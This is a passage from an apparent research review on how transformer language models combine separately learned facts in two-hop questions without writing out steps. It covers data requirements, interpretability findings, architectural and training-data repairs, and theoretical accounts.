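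The question about the creator of someone's favourite language looks more like an OI case, because the invented fact comes first and the real fact about Scala comes second. Llama 3's pretraining text may well mention the creator of the language behind some well-known program, which would give the model examples of that fact used as a second hop. This is a guess about the training data, but it fits the model's partial success. Ye and colleagues suggest that a lack of second-hop examples could explain why large models have difficulty combining facts they can recall individually, but they warn that large models have much richer knowledge and probably process it differently.

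### The cost of longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data a network needs as the chain of facts gets longer. They wrote the facts as English sentences, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and put all the facts about one person in one paragraph. Each fact in a chain is about a different person, so no two facts in a chain shared a paragraph. The training set included every paragraph and a sample of questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the test used other questions with chains of the same length.

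They increased the number of training questions in steps until the network, a 12-layer GPT-2, got more than 80% of the test questions right:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **250 people, 10 relations** | | | |
| Training questions needed | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Possible questions | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| **500 people, 20 relations** | | | |
| Training questions needed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
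| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |

The researchers tried no other amounts for two-hop questions, so a smaller number might have been enough. The change from failure to success was abrupt. With 500 people, a million four-hop training questions gave 6.3% accuracy, and two million gave 100%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Testing three chain lengths, with coarse steps in the amount of data, can't establish the exact form of the curve, but the growth is certainly steep. As the number of hops rose, the required share of all possible questions fell, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% in the larger data set, so the network was not just memorising answers.

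Questions that chain more facts require more training examples mainly because there are more ways to combine the relations. With 20 relations there are 20² = 400 possible pairs but 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the network learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, the same number that had been enough for two hops, even though it still had to chain four facts each time.

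Starting with easier questions reduced the number of training questions needed to learn four-hop questions from 2 million to 232,000. The network trained first on two-hop questions, then on two-hop and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three lengths. The total included 32,000 two-hop, 100,000 three-hop and 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing the same easier questions in from the beginning helped much less, so most of the improvement came from the order. Even with this curriculum, longer chains needed more data. The amount of data needed grew just as steeply for pretrained GPT-2 and versions with up to 770 million parameters.

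Longer chains also needed more layers. On the smaller data set, a network needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four on three-hop questions and five on four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers:

*L* ≥ *k* ÷ (8*pdH*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *k* the number of hops, *p* the number of bits used for each value, *d* the width of the network and *H* the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about, and the bound holds for the worst case, since some sets of relations allow shortcuts. The bound is much lower than the measured depths. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't require a second layer until a chain has more than a million hops. It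 supports the idea that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it doesn't explain why four hops took five layers.

### Whether the long wait is necessary

Training a network for 50 times longer than it takes to fit the data takes a lot of computation. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied data could replace the extra training. They copied Wang and colleagues' 40,000 facts but used a looped transformer, a network that passes its intermediate result through the same layers more than once. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers in a similar way lets a network eventually succeed at out-of-distribution composition.

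The looped network fitted its original training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to identify the right bridge entity internally for questions about reserved facts, but it needed about a million steps in total to reliably use that entity to reach the right answer. When He and colleagues added two-hop training examples that used the reserved facts in both positions, the network succeeded within 300,000 steps by the same internal route. They argue that the network builds this route early, for facts it has practised, and spends the rest of training connecting the other facts to it, so grokking is not the sudden discovery of a new way to reason.

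However, the added examples change the task. Once a reserved fact has appeared in both positions, it is no longer reserved, so the OO questions become II questions. The experiment shows that suitable data can replace long training, but not that a network can succeed without at least one of them.

When He and colleagues added only examples with the reserved facts in the second position, accuracy on new questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking. Unexpectedly, the bridge entity no longer appeared in the middle of the computation when the network answered correctly. They call this "fake grokking". A high score on unseen combinations therefore does not show that a network is chaining facts in the intended way, even when the experimenter controls every training example. He and colleagues did not determine which other mixtures of data have this effect.

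In their last experiment, the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, they taught their already trained networks 2,000 new atomic facts, along with 8,000 old ones and two-hop examples built only from old facts. A network that had learned the intended route could use a new fact as the first hop almost at once. When the new fact was the second hop, the network often found the bridge entity but still gave the wrong answer, unless it had another long period of training or many more examples involving the new facts. The "fake grokked" network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all.

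This supports reading the Scala experiment as an OI case, since the new fact worked as a first hop there too. It also suggests that looped networks may not use a fact equally well in either position, although one might have expected them to. He et al. limit their conclusions to networks that share layers.

### Facts known to different experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the situation in Swanson's example, where different specialists know different facts, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, replaced the names with fictional ones, and divided the facts into 5,000 clusters. Each simulated expert knows one cluster and writes paragraphs only from it. No expert could answer a question that needs facts from two clusters, and no paragraph contains both facts.

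Unlike the other studies here, Abreu and colleagues started from a pretrained model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs and up to 80,000 two-hop facts that a single expert could have known. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. On questions that spanned two experts, its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop facts and reached 34% with all 80,000. A model could reach 20% through shortcuts, such as always giving the answer that most often goes with the second relation.

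Rewording the paragraphs in various ways raised the score to 37%, but rewording the two-hop examples had no effect. The model scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

The gain over the shortcut baseline is modest, but it comes from facts with a realistic structure and from documents that never overlap. It also confirms that practice in combining facts within a field can carry over to combinations across fields. The 34% figure covers all the cross-expert questions together, but some of the facts in them must also have appeared in the two-hop training examples. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the model would do best on questions where the second fact had already been a second hop in training. Scoring those questions separately would show whether the model could combine any facts it had learned or only those it had practised combining.

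### What ordinary text would have to contain

Experimenters who control the whole training set can change one part of it and observe the effect. This control let Ye and colleagues attribute a failure to missing second-hop examples rather than to poor recall, unfamiliar names or the wrong amount of training. There is good evidence that standard networks of this kind can use a fact as a second hop without writing out the steps only if that fact served as a second hop in training. Looped networks avoid this requirement in some cases, but not for the new facts in He and colleagues' last experiment.

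These studies can't establish how often web text meets the requirement. Ye and colleagues defend their high proportion of two-hop examples as realistic, arguing that chained descriptions are probably more common than isolated facts and that most entities appear in richly connected contexts. They give no counts. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites Abramov and colleagues' finding that natural text often has too few inferred facts per atomic fact to trigger grokking, although adding synthetic inferences can raise the ratio enough.

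Both claims could be true, but of different facts. Many texts refer indirectly to a famous programming language or a capital city, but few refer indirectly to the birthplace of a private individual. Pan and colleagues also describe evidence that, in large-scale pretraining, models shift from memorising to generalising at different times in different subject areas. A large model might then combine facts well in one field and poorly in another, and an average over many fields would not accurately describe its performance in either.

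Artificial facts also lack the regularities of real ones. In Wang and colleagues' data, the identity of a person's spouse gives no clue to where the spouse was born, so the network has to recall the birthplace as a separate fact. Real couples often come from the same country, so a model can guess a spouse's country without chaining facts together, and training may put less pressure on it to learn chaining. Wang and colleagues accept that their experiments are some distance from practice, but consider this justified because they know exactly what the network learned from.

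## What measurements inside the network show, and the repairs they suggest

Ye and colleagues' small networks could use a fact as a second hop only if it had already served as one in training. Accuracy scores alone can't explain why, so some researchers have examined what the layers compute. After each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token of its input. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, turns a state from an earlier layer into a word prediction by applying the network's final step to it. In patching, researchers copy a state from one layer or run into another and check whether the answer changes.

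For an internal state *h*, the logit lens gives these probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*E*ᵀ LayerNorm(*h*))

LayerNorm rescales the state, *E* contains one vector for each word, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If "Hay" gets a high probability after layer 5, Hay can be read from the state at that point. This doesn't prove that the network uses that information, so researchers also need patching.

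### One question, layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues applied both techniques to an eight-layer network trained on artificial facts like those Wang and colleagues had used. In the running example, its input would be the three tokens "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace". Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the network can work out Hay at "spouse" but has to produce "Showing" at "birthplace".

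By layer 5, Hay had a high probability at the "spouse" position. After that layer, the probability of the token "birthplace" at the last position began to fall and that of "Showing" began to rise. Zhang and colleagues take layer 5 as the turning point between the two hops. Earlier in training, after 3,000 steps, "Showing" was already likely although Hay was not yet clearly readable, which suggests that the network was retrieving memorised answers. The two-stage pattern was in place by 100,000 steps.

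*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested another eight-layer network on questions built from reserved facts, which the network had learned only individually. The bridge entity was readable at the right position, so the network had completed the first hop, but it failed at the second and did not produce the answer.

Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 8B failed differently. It could not complete the first hop for unfamiliar couples, even after extra training to represent the spouse. A diagnosis that fits the small networks may therefore not apply to the fine-tuned ones.

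Large models that learned real facts in pretraining seem to follow the same order as the small networks. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that these models identify the bridge entity in early layers and the answer only later. The researchers then copied a later state back into an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), this recovered the right answer to up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong. The copied state goes through the earlier layers again, so the result supports the idea that the second fact was sometimes stored in layers the computation had already passed. The 66% is an upper limit because a question counted as recovered if any placement of the copied state worked.

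A model can also reach an answer by two routes at once. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer. A correct answer can therefore come partly from inference and partly from a shortcut, and a test that scores only the answer can't separate the two.

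### Whether Hay is the same Hay everywhere

In training, a network may reach Hay through several facts, such as that she is Russ's spouse or that she is Ann's sister. If the network's state for Hay depended on which fact it had used, the later layers would have to learn her birthplace separately for each one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching. They took a two-hop training question that goes through Hay and replaced the layer 5 state that represented her with the state the network forms for "Ann's sister". If the network still answers "Showing", the two states are interchangeable. The answer might already have been present at the last position, so they also replaced the state there with one from a question with a different answer. As a further control, they replaced Hay's state with random noise. Accuracy dropped, so the network depended on that state.

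Early in training, most of the swaps failed. Swaps that used states from practised facts started to work at about the time the network began to answer new combinations of those facts. Swaps that used states from reserved facts started to work later, as the network learned to use those facts as first hops. This would explain why Ye and colleagues' networks mastered the II questions before the OI questions.

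The swaps show directly that the later layers can accept Hay from any of these contexts. This ability is plausibly what lets the network answer new questions, but that is an inference from timing. Zhang and colleagues also found that the states reflect how the facts connect. Two entities had more similar states if many of the same entities and relations led to them, or if they led to many of the same entities.

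### Passing on an answer instead of looking it up

By the end of training, the network could find Hay even from a reserved fact, so the failure had to come from a later step. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training on single facts, where the lower layers find Showing by layer 5 and the upper layers only have to convert it into the output word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay instead, so the upper layers have to look up her birthplace.

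Zhang and colleagues first tested this account by using a linear map to predict the network's final state from an earlier one. For single facts, this worked almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards, so the upper layers did little more than change the state's format. For two-hop questions, it worked much less well at layer 5, because the network still had to combine Hay with the birthplace relation.

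Second, they blocked attention from the last position to the position holding Hay, three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 barely affected accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but barely affected two-hop questions. The network therefore looks up birthplaces in different layers for the two kinds of question, as the account requires.

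Balesni and colleagues had suggested that a model represents Hay differently as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. Zhang and colleagues measured this in their network by comparing the state at layer 5, after the network had inferred Hay from "Russ, spouse", with the state after layer 1 when "Hay" was in the input. The cosine similarity was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

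That number alone is weak evidence. Different layers of an ordinary network need not encode an entity in the same way, so low similarity would be unsurprising even in a network that chains facts well. A stronger test is to remove the mismatch and see whether the network can then combine the reserved facts. Several groups have done this in small networks. For fine-tuned language models, the mismatch is still mostly a hypothesis. Balesni and colleagues' attempt to supervise the bridge entity can't settle it, because their model did not get past the first hop.

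### Giving the upper layers practice

The most direct repair is to train the upper layers to do the missing lookup. Zhang and colleagues took a fully trained network and recorded its internal states at layer 5 for every entity and relation. They fed these states in pairs into layer 6, for example the state for Hay with the state for "birthplace", and trained layers 6 to 8 to output "Showing". They did this for all the reserved facts, alternating with ordinary training so that the network would not lose what it had already learned. No training example chained a reserved fact to another.

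Accuracy on questions with a reserved second fact rose substantially, whereas 3.5 million steps of ordinary training had barely improved it. The extra phase took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. This is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked the lookup, since everything else about the network stayed nearly the same. The method is limited in practice because the experimenter has to know where the first hop ends and needs a clean state for each entity, which is much easier to get when every entity is a single symbol.

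Teaching the upper half to look things up is not enough if the lower half delivers Hay in a form that the upper half can't use. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers the vectors that represent words in the network's input, instead of the states from layer 5. The network then answered nearly all questions with a practised first fact and a reserved second one, but only about 4% of those in which both facts were reserved. Its accuracy with a reserved fact as the first hop fell from over 80% to about 6%. Training the upper and lower halves separately on the single facts raised accuracy to about 15% with both facts reserved and about 25% with a reserved fact as the first hop.

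### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer avoids the problem by running the same layers twice. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers identical to the bottom four, so the second pass can use whatever the lower half has learned about Hay's birthplace, provided the first pass produces a representation of Hay that resembles the word "Hay" in the input. Training with shared weights apparently produces this resemblance. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network, compared with −0.003 in the ordinary one.

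The looped networks could combine reserved facts without any two-hop examples that used them. Zhang and colleagues tried two designs, one like GPT-2 and one like Llama, on artificial symbols and on real facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Network and data | Both facts practised | Only the second fact practised | Only the first fact practised | Neither fact practised |
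|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama design, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 design, real facts | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama design, real facts | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The 84% may be too high, since Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give about 60% for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are far above the ordinary network's near-zero score. Looped networks with more layers did better on the questions with a reserved second fact.

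Kohli and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. They trained a block of four layers and ran it once, twice, four times or eight times. Run once, the block is an ordinary four-layer network, and it failed completely on the reserved facts. Two passes were enough for some success, and four passes reached it after about 2,000 rounds through the training data instead of 7,000. An ordinary network with eight separate layers does as much computation as two passes through the four-layer block and has more weights to store facts in, but it scored zero on the reserved facts however long they trained it. The benefit must therefore come from reusing the weights rather than from extra computation.

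With four passes, the looped network memorised its training data after about 100 rounds of training, then learned new combinations of practised facts, and combined reserved facts only after roughly 10,000 rounds. Kohli and colleagues also report that looped networks can answer questions with longer chains than any in training if they run more passes, although too many passes make the answers worse.

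He and colleagues' looped networks, by contrast, still had trouble using newly taught facts as second hops. Timing may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues kept the reserved facts in the training data throughout the long training, whereas He and colleagues added their new facts to a network that was already trained. Anyone updating a looped language model with new documents would also be adding facts to a trained network.

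### Changing the position of a fact

Retraining selected layers and sharing weights both require changes to how the network works. Venuto and Venuto asked whether different training data would be enough for an ordinary one. In a single fact, "Hay" is the first token and "birthplace" the second. In a two-hop question, "birthplace" is third, and the network has to represent Hay at the second position. They therefore repeated every single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front:

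- Ordinary form: Hay, birthplace → Showing
- Added form: placeholder, Hay, birthplace → Showing

The added form puts Hay and her birthplace where they would be in a two-hop question, though it contains no new information and no chain of facts.

Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer network on a small, dense set of facts, with 200 entities that each had all 20 relations. With the added examples, the network eventually answered every question built from two reserved facts. Without them, it stayed near zero. They then removed parts of the recipe one at a time:

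- When only the reserved facts appeared in the added form, the network could not combine them.
- When only some of the reserved facts appeared in that form, it succeeded partially.
- When the training data contained no two-hop examples at all, it failed even on facts it would otherwise have learned to combine.

The first result is the most informative. Seeing a reserved fact in the right position is enough only if practised facts appear in the same form too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the added form to the two-hop examples, so that the network processes all facts in that form the same way.

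It is unclear how well this repair fits Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis. With the placeholder, Hay is still in the input, so the lower layers could still look up her birthplace and leave the upper layers without practice. Venuto and Venuto judged the repair by accuracy and did not trace internal states. The repaired network might have learned the intended two steps or, like He and colleagues' "fake grokked" network, reached the right answers in some other way. The logit lens could help show which happened.

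The method also worked less well with more facts. On Wang and colleagues' larger data set, accuracy began to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. Giving the added form to only some of the reserved facts did not work at all on this data set. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training would have closed the gap, but they did not have the computing power to check.

### Adding statements that something is itself

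In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu proposed a simple repair. They added training examples in which the input and the correct output are the same bridge entity, such as "Hay → Hay". The rest of the training data consisted of single facts, with no two-hop questions. On the simplest data, small networks trained this way answered two-hop questions that they otherwise failed.

To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network that adds up separate contributions from the input tokens. Its score for "Showing" in the two-hop question is:

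score(Showing) = contribution of "Russ" + contribution of "spouse" + contribution of "birthplace"

The two relations only determine whether the answer is a person or a city, so the choice of city depends on the contribution of "Russ". Without the added examples, nothing in training teaches the model to associate "Russ" with Showing more than with any other city.

With the added identity examples, "Hay" has to contribute strongly to both "Hay", because of the added example, and "Showing", because of the birthplace fact. "Russ" has to contribute strongly to "Hay" because of the marriage. Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which many tokens share a few patterns, which Lin and colleagues describe mathematically as solutions with a small nuclear norm. In the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, "Russ" shares the pattern of "Hay", so it also contributes to "Showing". Lin and colleagues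 prove that the simplified network answers the new questions correctly with the added examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for a different idealised network, in which the representations of Russ and Hay become aligned only if training includes the identity examples.

In this solution, the network answers through a direct link from Russ to Showing, without looking up Hay's birthplace. In the revised version of their paper, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), Lin and colleagues conclude that standard transformers also tend to solve the task by this kind of shortcut. Training created the link by combining two separately stated facts, before anyone asked the question. No training text mentioned Russ and Showing together, whereas the shortcuts that spoil tests on real facts come from text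 that mentions both items.

Such a link ignores which relation the question mentions first. If Russ has a spouse, a boss and a teacher, a network that associated him with all three of their birthplaces would be right a third of the time. Accuracy did fall as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations. Starting the network with smaller weights, or using stronger weight decay, slowed the decline. Venuto and Venuto tried an adapted version on their own data, with 20 possible relations at each hop and no two-hop examples, and got no correct combinations.

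When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several large pretrained models on real facts, adding identity-bridge examples did not significantly improve their answers to two-hop questions. They suggest that pretraining had already taught the models to restate names. As evidence for the direct link, they asked the models incomplete questions, such as in which city a novel "was born", without mentioning its author. Fine-tuning on single facts raised the probability the models gave to the author's birthplace. Yang and colleagues look for this same behavior as a sign of a shortcut, so the result supports Lin and colleagues' account but makes the models' correct answers less impressive.

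### The identity bridge and the reversal curse

The method has had more success with facts that models can recall in only one direction. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) randomly paired real names into 100 married couples and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on who each woman's husband was. The model then scored about 0% when asked for each man's wife. Adding the plain statements that Alice's name is Alice and Bob's name is Bob made no difference.

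What worked was a different way of saying that Alice is Alice. Ma and colleagues trained the model on three statements for each couple:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (They repeated this six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then named Bob's wife correctly about 50% of the time, and did about as well on a second task with parents and children. In this form, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and training also states who the wife of "Alice's husband" is. The model only has to apply that fact to Bob. This resembles Mehri and Schütze's experiment, in which a model extended new labels to places that shared something with those it had trained on.

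The model never trained on reversed facts such as "The wife of Bob is Alice," as Ma and colleagues stress, but it did train on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." That sentence gives it practice in answering questions about wives, with the right woman as the answer. The experiment shows that a model can transfer that answer from a description ("Alice's husband") to a name ("Bob"). It is weaker evidence that a model can work out the reverse of a fact from the forward statement alone.

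The result was also fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when names were single-token numbers, but 10% when names were three tokens long. Lowering the weight decay from 0.30 to 0.15 reduced accuracy from 55% to 12%. The model also learned a competing habit of repeating whichever name came last in the question, so it answered "Bob" when asked for the name of Bob's wife.

### New facts in larger models

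The upper-layer retraining and the placeholder method have so far worked only in eight-layer networks trained from scratch on symbols. The evidence for looping also comes from small networks, although some of them learned real facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for a related problem in pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on facts that were new to the models, taken from a biomedical and an academic database. In one example, the model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then has to name the drug that targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

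After training on 1,000 facts at once, the models recalled at least 97% of them but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions. Larger models did not consistently do better. The models scored between 77% and 98% on another task, finding what two entities have in common. But the right answer in that task is also the answer to each single-fact question, so a model can often succeed by repeating what it has memorised.

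Dai and colleagues then patched each model with its own states. While the model processed a two-hop question, they copied its state for the named entity, the equivalent of Russ, from one layer to another, and tried every pair of layers. The table gives the results for three Qwen 2.5 models on the biomedical questions, in percent correct:

| Model size | No change | Model writes out its steps | Best placement of an unrelated entity's state | Best placement of the entity's own state |
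|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7 billion | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Across all the models and both databases, the best placement multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the information but it did not reach the layers where they could use it.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers works, and the best pair can differ between questions. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, so each question gets 1,296 attempts. Dai and colleagues copied the unrelated entity's state only into the same layer, which allows 36 attempts, so the two columns are not a fair comparison. A more convincing control used a separate set of runs where the model had failed. Patching at the named entity gave an average score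 of 0.64, compared with 0.14 at a random position.

The useful states came from both early and late layers, and both worked best when copied into the middle layers. If the only problem were that information arrived too late, as in Biran and colleagues' account, moving early states to later layers should not help. Dai and colleagues therefore argue that storage and use are misaligned in both directions. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they moved the state for Russ rather than the state for Hay, so the improvement doesn't show whether the first hop, the second or both had failed.

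In other runs, Dai and colleagues taught a model only the facts behind a single question and tracked it over 30 rounds of training. In 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch placement produced the right answer as soon as the model had memorised the facts. Without patching, the model could answer at that point in only 12% and 5% of them. Once the model has memorised the facts, the training loss is so small that it hardly changes the weights, which may be why many runs never succeeded. But a model that has just trained on two facts has few recently seen answers to choose from, and it may give the second fact's answer simply because it is recent. The runs with 1,000 facts are therefore better evidence about combining facts.

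To fix the diagnosed problem, Dai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that makes the entity's state halfway through the network resemble its state three-quarters of the way through. The models still trained only on single facts, and nobody patched them afterwards. Two-hop accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 9.6% to 18.7% in the 3-billion one. Two Llama models improved by about a fifth, to 10.6% and 15.7%. Accuracy rose with every random seed, but applying the same term to the tokens just before the entity did not help.

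In preliminary runs on one model, pulling a later layer towards an earlier one helped about as much as pulling the earlier one towards the later. This fits the finding that both early and late states are useful, and it suggests that similarity between layers matters more than moving information backwards. Looped networks make the layers fully alike by using the same weights for every pass, and they combined most of the reserved facts in small experiments. Dai and colleagues' models were much larger and had learned their new facts in ordinary fine-tuning, and the best of them still failed more than four-fifths of the two-hop questions.

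## What theory predicts about facts learned apart

Theorists have tried to derive the failure to combine facts from how models learn. Their proofs cover models much simpler than Llama 3 8B, so how well the results apply to real models depends on which of their assumptions real models don't meet.

### Pairs that never appear together

A document is usually about a few closely related things. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that this is why writing out steps helps language models. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on a country names the capital, and the page on the capital describes its climate, but the country's page typically doesn't mention that climate. A model that has learned from documents like these will do better if it names Paris before describing the climate.

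They treat this as a problem of estimating probabilities. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, and each is "yes" half the time. Training shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. When A is "yes", B is "yes" with probability 0.9. C is "yes" with probability 0.9 if B is, and 0.1 if B isn't. If A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

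A model that knows both links can get this figure by writing down a value for B and then predicting C from it. Each attempt gives 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the value it writes, but the average over many attempts is 0.82. If the model has to predict C directly from A, it has no examples of A and C together to learn from, so it predicts 0.5.

The theorem covers a chain of variables in which each one depends only on the one before it. Every training example shows two neighbours in the chain. The theorem describes the model *q* that minimises this quantity:

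*R*(*q*) = *H*(*p*, *q*) + *H*(*u*, *q*)

*H* is the cross-entropy, the average training loss over a distribution of examples. The first term uses *p*, the distribution of the training data. The second term uses *u*, in which every possible sequence is equally likely, and keeps the model from becoming too certain. For two neighbouring variables, the best *q* is a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. For variables that never appear together, only the second term applies, so the best *q* is the even guess alone. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for such pairs, estimates made through the intermediate variables have a smaller squared bias than direct ones.

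In the example, suppose the mixture gives the true probabilities a weight of 0.9. The model's estimate for each link is then 0.86 instead of 0.9, and chaining gives about 0.76. That is below the correct value of 0.82, but much closer to it than 0.5 is.

The proof also assumes a kind of symmetry between the values of the variables, which the example satisfies. C is "yes" half the time, so its overall frequency equals an even guess. If C were "yes" 80% of the time, the theorem would predict a direct guess of 0.5, but Prystawski and colleagues found that trained networks tend towards the overall frequency, which would be 0.8 here. They say their theory doesn't explain this.

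For their experiment, they generated 10 artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and random links between them. They trained a 10-layer network on a million samples from each world, and each sample showed only variables from one neighbourhood. For 25 strongly related pairs in each world, they made sure no sample contained both variables. The network's estimates for these pairs were more accurate when it first generated values for other variables, even when it chose those variables itself. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate steps also made little difference when the samples contained nearly all the variables, or when the neighbourhoods came from a different world and so grouped variables that had little to do with each other.

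Local training also needed less data. After about 200 million tokens, the locally trained network predicted as well step by step as a second network did directly after about 650 million. The second network saw nearly everything at once, including the test pairs together.

One detail of the results doesn't fit the theorem. If the locally trained networks had learned nothing about the held-out pairs, their direct predictions should have stayed close to the overall frequencies. Their mean squared distance from those frequencies was about 0.115, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the networks trained on the wrong neighbourhoods. Some of that distance may be error, but it suggests that the locally trained networks had learned something about pairs that never appeared together in their training data.

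The theorem can't account for this because it assumes each probability can be set separately, so learning about one pair can't change the estimate for another. A transformer uses the same weights for every pair. The theorem fits Balesni and colleagues' main result, where models did no better than chance on questions about Russ's spouse but did well when they could write out the middle step. It doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' networks, which learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, or the 20% that Llama 3 8B scored on questions like the one about Scala. It also assumes that the model has both links in a usable form, which Hu and colleagues' models probably lacked on two of their tasks.

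### The cost of storing every fact twice

A network could also fail because answering immediately takes up more of its memory. Earlier research found that a transformer can store at most about 2 bits of information per parameter (adjustable weight). *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) used this figure to work out how small networks answer two-hop questions.

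To answer immediately, an ordinary network needs a second copy of Hay's birthplace in its later layers. If it may write "Hay" first, one copy is enough. Take a world of 1,024 people, each with 16 relations to other people. Identifying one person out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. There are 16,384 single facts and 262,144 two-hop questions. Leaving aside the space for the names themselves, the costs are as follows:

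| How the network answers | What it has to store | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out the middle step | Every fact once | 163,840 | 81,920 |
| Looks up both facts internally | Every fact twice | 327,680 | 163,840 |
| Recalls a memorised answer | Every two-hop answer | 2,621,440 | 1,310,720 |

Storing a second copy of every fact doubles the space needed, but memorising every two-hop answer takes eight times as much space as the two copies together. The saving from storing facts twice shrinks as the number of relations per person falls. With only two relations, both approaches would take the same space.

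Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 fictional people. When the networks answered immediately, the amount they learned fitted the "stored twice" account better than either alternative. When they wrote out the middle step, they learned more than that account allows and approached the limit for storing each fact once. The fit was rough. On single facts, the networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, and the curves for two-hop questions bent in ways the theory doesn't predict.

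Every fact appeared in training as a single-hop question, but the researchers left certain facts, people or relations out of one position in the two-hop training questions. Without CoT, the networks never succeeded on questions that used the missing item in that position. This further suggests that the networks had no single reusable copy of each fact, which would have let them answer these questions easily.

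This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about the second hop, but not the first. Their networks eventually learned to use an unpractised fact as a first hop, as long as most other facts had been practised, but Johnston and colleagues' networks never did. The studies used different data and training, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

Johnston and colleagues also found no sign of the bridge entity inside the networks. They trained classifiers to read it from the internal states, and the classifiers did no better on networks that seemed to chain facts than on networks that seemed to memorise answers. The evidence for two copies is therefore indirect. Some networks that wrote out their steps with CoT still failed when a familiar name or relation appeared in an unfamiliar position.

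A network with too little capacity can also get stuck in a bad solution. In one experiment, each person had only four relations and training included ten two-hop questions for every single-hop one, so each two-hop answer appeared about 2.5 times as often as each single fact. The smallest networks used their capacity to memorise two-hop answers and learned little about the single facts, although they would have done better overall by learning the facts and chaining them. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that more two-hop facts help, because their ratio is between numbers of distinct facts, regardless of how often each is repeated.

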